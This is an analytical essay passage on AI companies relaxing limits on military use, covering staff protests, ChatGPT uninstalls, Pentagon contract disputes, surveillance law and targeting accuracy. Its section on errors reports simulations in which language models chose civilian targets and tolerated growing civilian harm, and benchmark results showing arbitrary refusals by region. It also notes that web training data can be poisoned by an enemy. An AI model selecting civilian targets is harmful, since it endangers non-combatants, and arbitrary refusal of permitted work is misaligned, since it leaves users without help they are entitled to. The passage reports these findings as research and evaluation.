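Staff protests probably helped. The group No Azure for Apartheid had disrupted company events, and Microsoft had fired five employees in connection with the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. But employees had protested for months without this result. Then, in August, journalists described a specific breach of a rule that Microsoft had already written. Protesters and reporters could hold Microsoft to that rule because it was clear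 and public. Smith thanked The Guardian for information that the company could not get itself.

The step was also limited, because Microsoft kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups asked the company to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and government.

Microsoft's later dealings with the Pentagon suggest that the customer's power matters too. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March 2026, which Google declined to do, according to Turner. On 1 May it was among the eight companies that agreed to supply classified networks for "lawful operational use". The two decisions may be consistent if Microsoft's agreement still prohibits mass surveillance, but outsiders don't know whether it does. However, the Pentagon had just shown that it could try to exclude a company from the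 American defence market, a threat Unit 8200 could not make against Microsoft.

### Staff letters and resignations

Google's employees had forced the company out of Project Maven in 2018. In 2026 they had less success.

In late February, about 250 people at Google DeepMind and Google's research division signed a petition organised by Turner, whose account is the source for most of the figures here. They asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March, 18 people at DeepMind signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, as did Dean. More than 600 employees then signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, and about a thousand had signed by early May, according to Nolan's article on the employee revolt.

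Turner had judged that Google would not change its position if a hundred engineers left, but might if one irreplaceable person did. He had lunch with Dean and drafted a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. It would have required human control over each attack and banned using AI to profile people not already under investigation, while allowing missile defence and logistics. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an evaluation, and Google signed on 27 April. Turner left over the deal and knows of one other person who did, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android.

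The protests may still have slowed the agreement. The New York Times, as quoted by Turner, reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because of its withdrawal in 2018, and that the employees' signatures on the brief had added to their concern. Turner takes some credit for the delay. If he is right, the pressure held up the agreement for a few weeks but did not improve its terms, and it may have made the Pentagon favor suppliers whose employees protest less.

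Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened employees' position. Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made it harder for employees to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had never heard of the new deal because management had not announced it. These accounts suggest that employee resistance to military work was weaker in 2026 than in 2018, and that this contributed to the change along with any new pressure.

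OpenAI also faced dissent over its agreement, and at least one senior employee resigned.

### Users leave ChatGPT

OpenAI's customers could delete its app in seconds, a problem that Google mostly escaped. On Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced its deal, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% from the day before. The usual daily change was 9%, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). One-star reviews in Apple's store grew by 775% that Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

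Many users went to Anthropic. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States that weekend and led on all phones by Monday. Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested that OpenAI had handed its biggest rival a victory by taking the Pentagon contract (*Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026). The operator of an Instagram account called "quitGPT" told Axios that it gained about 10,000 followers after the news (*Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

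These percentages may make the change seem larger than it was. A 295% rise means about four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but the reports do not give the number of people, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. A top App Store ranking depends on new downloads over a short period, not on how many people use an app.

The reaction still seems to have had an effect, since OpenAI added its clauses on domestic surveillance that Monday. Altman was presumably considering employees and legal critics as well as users, so each group's influence is hard to judge.

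Google's deal two months later attracted much less attention, although its terms looked weaker. A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune suspected Google was hoping that people had moved on since the reaction against OpenAI. Google is not known to have added any limits since.

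## Whether loosening the rules was justified

The commercial and political causes of the changes do not settle whether the changes were good. A developer that changes a rule to win a contract may still be right to change it. If OpenAI dropped its military ban only because it wanted the Pentagon's business, the army hospital that now drafts discharge letters with ChatGPT is no worse off for that. A sincere change can also be a mistake. Demis Hassabis seems to have honestly lost faith in written limits, but Google may still have been wrong to give up its pledge on surveillance.

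### Harmless and protective work

Blanket bans blocked work that few people object to. OpenAI's examples were repairing open-source software and preventing suicide among veterans, and Meta's licence would have stopped an army mechanic from asking Llama about a maintenance manual. This is a good argument for loosening the rules, but it applies mainly to OpenAI and Meta, because Anthropic and Google had never excluded armed forces as such.

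Narrower limits can also block protective work. The ban on missile defence that Emil Michael remembers from Anthropic's old contract could have led to deaths on a base under attack.

A developer can write exceptions to its rules for medicine, paperwork, defensive cybersecurity and missile defence, though the list would need regular updating. Some AI firms already had a simpler limit in mind. None of the decision-makers whom Bowne interviewed called ethics an absolute "deal breaker" for defence work, but they distinguished technology with both civilian and military uses from technology made for combat. One would probably have drawn the line at "things of a uniquely military capability". That distinction is harder to apply to a language model, since the same model can translate a menu and rank buildings for bombing, so a developer would have to apply it to each use instead of each product.

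OpenAI did roughly this in January 2024, when it stopped excluding soldiers as customers but kept its rules against weapons and injury. The change was therefore defensible in substance, though OpenAI explained it poorly. The same argument does not justify Meta's decision to let contractors plan operations with Llama, or Google's removal of a pledge that had never applied to hospital or payroll work. It also does not justify accepting any lawful use, which covers far more than harmless work.

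### Who should decide on lawful military uses

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) has argued most consistently that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military uses AI. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, took the same position in April. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, he wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

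There is a good case for letting elected governments, rather than AI developers, decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A developer with large sales in China might refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan, and many people who admired Anthropic for refusing the government's demands would then want the government to prevail.

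But AFPI's Thayer accepts that a company may "decline its business" with the government. He objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, his colleague O'Neill (2026) similarly argues that once a company's technology is intertwined with national security operations, the government may treat the company's conditions as a supply chain concern.

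On this view, a developer may stay out of military work or accept it unconditionally, but may not set conditions. It is hard to see why setting conditions is worse than staying out, provided the company states them before anyone signs. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the contract in July 2025. Officials accountable to voters had therefore agreed to the limits, though they were entitled to change their minds and buy from someone else.

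Thayer's *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) predicted that the government would simply use another AI system, as it had when Palantir took over Google's role in Project Maven. If switching is that easy, a supplier's refusal only inconveniences the government. It comes closer to a veto when there is no good substitute, which was the Pentagon's difficulty in February 2026. That is a reason to have several suppliers, but it doesn't mean each must accept every lawful use. Punishing suppliers for setting conditions may even leave the government with fewer to choose from. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warned that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding, technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk.

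### What "lawful" leaves open

The case for leaving the decision to the government also depends on how well the law protects people. In March, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in a brief to the D.C. Circuit that the law protects people badly (attached to *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026).

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena to demand certain data from communications and computing companies. It does not cover data brokers. One broker, X-Mode, paid app developers to include code that sent it their users' locations, then sold the data to US military customers. One of the apps was a popular Muslim prayer app. An analyst looking for people who had visited a mosque in Tulsa could therefore use a kind of data that the military has already bought.

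A file of phone movements may contain no names, but the ACLU and CDT wrote that AI can match the phones to people faster than any human, and can do this for everyone in the file. This supports Amodei's point that the law has not caught up with AI.

Officials also decide in secret what the law allows. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Justice Department lawyers approved warrantless wiretapping by the National Security Agency (NSA) and torture by the CIA, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. The NSA also collected records of almost every phone call in the United States, relying on a law about records "relevant" to an investigation. People who sue over such programmes often fail, because the government argues that they cannot show it watched them, or that the case would expose state secrets.

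Secrecy weakens democratic control because voters cannot punish a decision they do not know about. It does not remove that control, since congressional committees can review some secret programmes, but six senators and Elizabeth Warren had trouble learning even the terms of the Pentagon's AI contracts.

Thayer replied that anyone worried about lawful mass surveillance should take it to Congress. Most of his opponents agree that Congress should settle the question:

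- Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, wrote that AI targeting should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO" and called for decisions by legislatures, treaties and the public.
- Rosen considers contracts no substitute for rules on military AI.
- Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends adding limits to the annual defence bill for 2027.
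- The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job* defends Anthropic's limits as a stand-in for laws that Congress has not passed.

People disagree about what a developer should do in the meantime. A contractual limit seems acceptable because the government can get around it by changing suppliers, whereas someone whose movements an agency has mapped cannot undo the mapping.

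The limits companies set still have gaps. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. The ACLU and CDT left autonomous weapons out of their brief, so their argument about outdated privacy law does not automatically justify Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. The best argument for that limit concerns errors.

### Errors in intelligence and targeting

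Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, who had both criticised OpenAI's change in January 2024, made a broader case against military use that October. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that policymakers worried too much about whether chatbots could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, and too little about their use in surveillance and targeting.

Khlaaf and colleagues thought that the models were too inaccurate for military work and too easy to attack. Developers train them on huge collections of text and images from the web, where an enemy can plant malicious examples, and nobody can trace every source. Moving a finished model to a classified network does not remove what it has learned. The training data also includes personal information, which attackers can sometimes extract. They concluded that armed forces may need to keep their AI systems separate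 from commercial models altogether.

In 2024 their evidence on targeting was indirect. Their examples of deadly error included Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems that they acknowledged were not general-purpose models like GPT-4. Later evidence is more direct. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. In one case, Khlaaf said, a model mistranslated a word like "payment" as "payload", and people ended up on a target list.

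Researchers have also tested models in invented or disguised wars. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose civilian targets, with Llama ordering an average of 3.47 strikes on them per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on. These were older public models, and Drinkall did not claim the results predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

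Newer models did better on a different test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and measured how often their plans complied with the law of war when a legal constraint applied.

| Model | Lawful plans | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
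| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% | 0.7–1.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27%. Compressing the small models to run faster reduced the share of plans that were lawful to between 7.5% and 14.5%. This is worrying for weapons and vehicles without a network connection, because they may have room only for a small model and the developer cannot see what the model does.

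The refusal figures give some support to the case for government models such as Claude Gov. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude but produced fewer lawful plans, so a model that refuses less is not necessarily more dangerous. Refusals were also arbitrary. The three leading commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union.

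The scores should be treated with some caution because three language models marked the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers, and all three were among the models tested. Li and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with officers, who also misjudge proportionality and strike the wrong targets.

The best reply to the reliability objection is that a commander only needs a model that makes the whole process more accurate than tired people working alone. Models are improving quickly, and a good one might notice a school that an analyst missed. The Pentagon says its civilian protection centre built a layer of civilian data for Maven, as well as an AI assistant that cut the time for validating such data by 97% in an Army exercise.

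Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, are unconvinced in *Testing the Limits* (2026). They point out that nobody has independently verified the 97% figure, and that faster checks are not necessarily better. They call the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties poor and contested. They also cite nearly 1,700 civilian deaths that Airwars documented in Iran during the first 40 days of the war. That number alone does not show that AI made the war deadlier, since nobody knows how many people the same campaign would have killed without AI.

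American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. An error rate of just 1% would have meant about 130 wrong targets. In September, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI may select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Testing could show whether the models are good enough, but there seems to be too little of it. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the tests developers use to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover the law of war or military decision support. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of 519 test questions based on American military rules, addresses the same gap.

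The Pentagon's own checks are also uneven. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the department's AI projects, including some for recognising targets. Officials said the projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The civilian protection centre shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

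On this evidence, developers had reasonable grounds to allow summaries and translations that a competent person checks, but not to allow the rapid ranking of targets. This conclusion counts against Anthropic too, because its red line concerns weapons that attack without a human decision, while Claude very likely helped choose targets that officers then approved. Shoker and Dorsey call the companies' red lines "a remarkably low bar" because they do not restrict such uses.

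### Influence from inside

Some people who accept all this still want careful developers to work with the military, because a company that leaves may be replaced by a careless one with a worse model. The test results give this argument some weight. If one model orders almost four times as many civilian strikes as another in the same simulations, it matters which one a command uses, even if neither developer has a say in operations.

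But a developer's public reputation for care may not apply to the model it supplies. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude rules out helping anyone to concentrate power illegitimately. Abiri points out that it covers only Anthropic's general models. The company told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Such a model could still be careful, but outsiders cannot use the published constitution to judge whether it is.

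A developer that supplies the military can also ask for limits. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions in 2025, when Claude had little competition on classified systems, but by September 2026 it had moved most of that work to other models. A company probably keeps its influence for about as long as the customer depends on it, and the customer has good reason to end that dependence. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* recommends that armed forces design their systems so they can replace any supplier's model.

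*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) described federal procurement rules in development that would require AI suppliers to grant "irrevocable rights" for lawful government use. A developer that accepted such a term could still advise the Pentagon but could no longer threaten to withdraw permission for lawful uses.

The argument for continuing to work with government customers also has no clear stopping point, because a company can defend each new concession as necessary to keep its influence. It is more convincing from a developer that has said in advance what would make it leave. The argument supports offering the military a better model, but it is a weak reason to give up limits on how that model is used.

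### Four tests of a change of mind

Even a defensible new rule can come about in a way that gives people little reason to trust the next one. Four questions help to judge whether a company reconsidered its rules legitimately:

- Did it tell the public what it was removing?
- Would its reasons still support the change if no contract followed?
- Do customers in similar positions get the same rules, or at least a stated reason for the difference?
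- Did any limit survive a demand that was costly to refuse?

These questions concern whether a company was honest and consistent, not whether its rules were good. A ban on missile defence would be a bad rule even if the company kept it under strong pressure to drop it. A company like xAI had few limits to begin with, so it had little to reconsider.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
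| Public notice | Poor in 2024, better in 2026 | Mostly good | Partial | Poor |
| Reasons independent of a contract | In 2024, but not in February 2026 | In 2024, but not for most of its 2026 offers | Partial | Partial |
| Equal treatment | In 2024, but unclear since 2025 | Partial | Poor | In 2025, but unclear since |
| Limits under a costly demand | Little evidence | Two survived | Untested | One project refused, few contract limits |

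**OpenAI** gave the worst notice in 2024, because its changelog described removing the military ban as a clarification. Its reason for the change, that veterans need help, was sound even without a contract, and the new rule applied to everyone. In February 2026, its wish to calm the dispute was a reason to sign an agreement, but didn't show that the terms were right. It later published extracts and principles. If it rejected the wording on "minimal refusal rates", as it says it did, that is some evidence that it held to a limit.

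**Anthropic** announced its 2024 exception and justified it by the special legal powers of governments, a reason that did not depend on a sale. But it has never explained how it selects agencies, and its rules for police made no allowance for a warrant. Most of its offers in the 2026 talks were meant to keep the customer. The two restrictions it kept are the clearest case of a developer holding to its limits when refusing a demand was costly. The restriction on weapons may be temporary, since Science Friday reported that Amodei had offered to help develop autonomous weapons with future versions of Claude. That offer is consistent with his objection to using current models, and it means the limit should end if the evidence changes.

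**Meta** publicised its waiver without mentioning the ban it was waiving. Its hope for an American standard in open models is a reason that does not depend on defence revenue, but it supports only part of the change. Meta has not published criteria that other countries could meet to be included in the waiver. No government is known to have demanded that Meta give up a limit it wanted to keep.

**Google** removed its pledges without saying so in the post that introduced their replacements. Its argument about democracies would hold even without a contract, but it is weak when applied to surveillance. Google did make a sacrifice when it left the drone contest after an ethics review. But it gave the Pentagon a different reason, so outsiders could not have learned from its answer that there were still things it would refuse to do. Two months later, it gave up any veto over lawful uses of Gemini.
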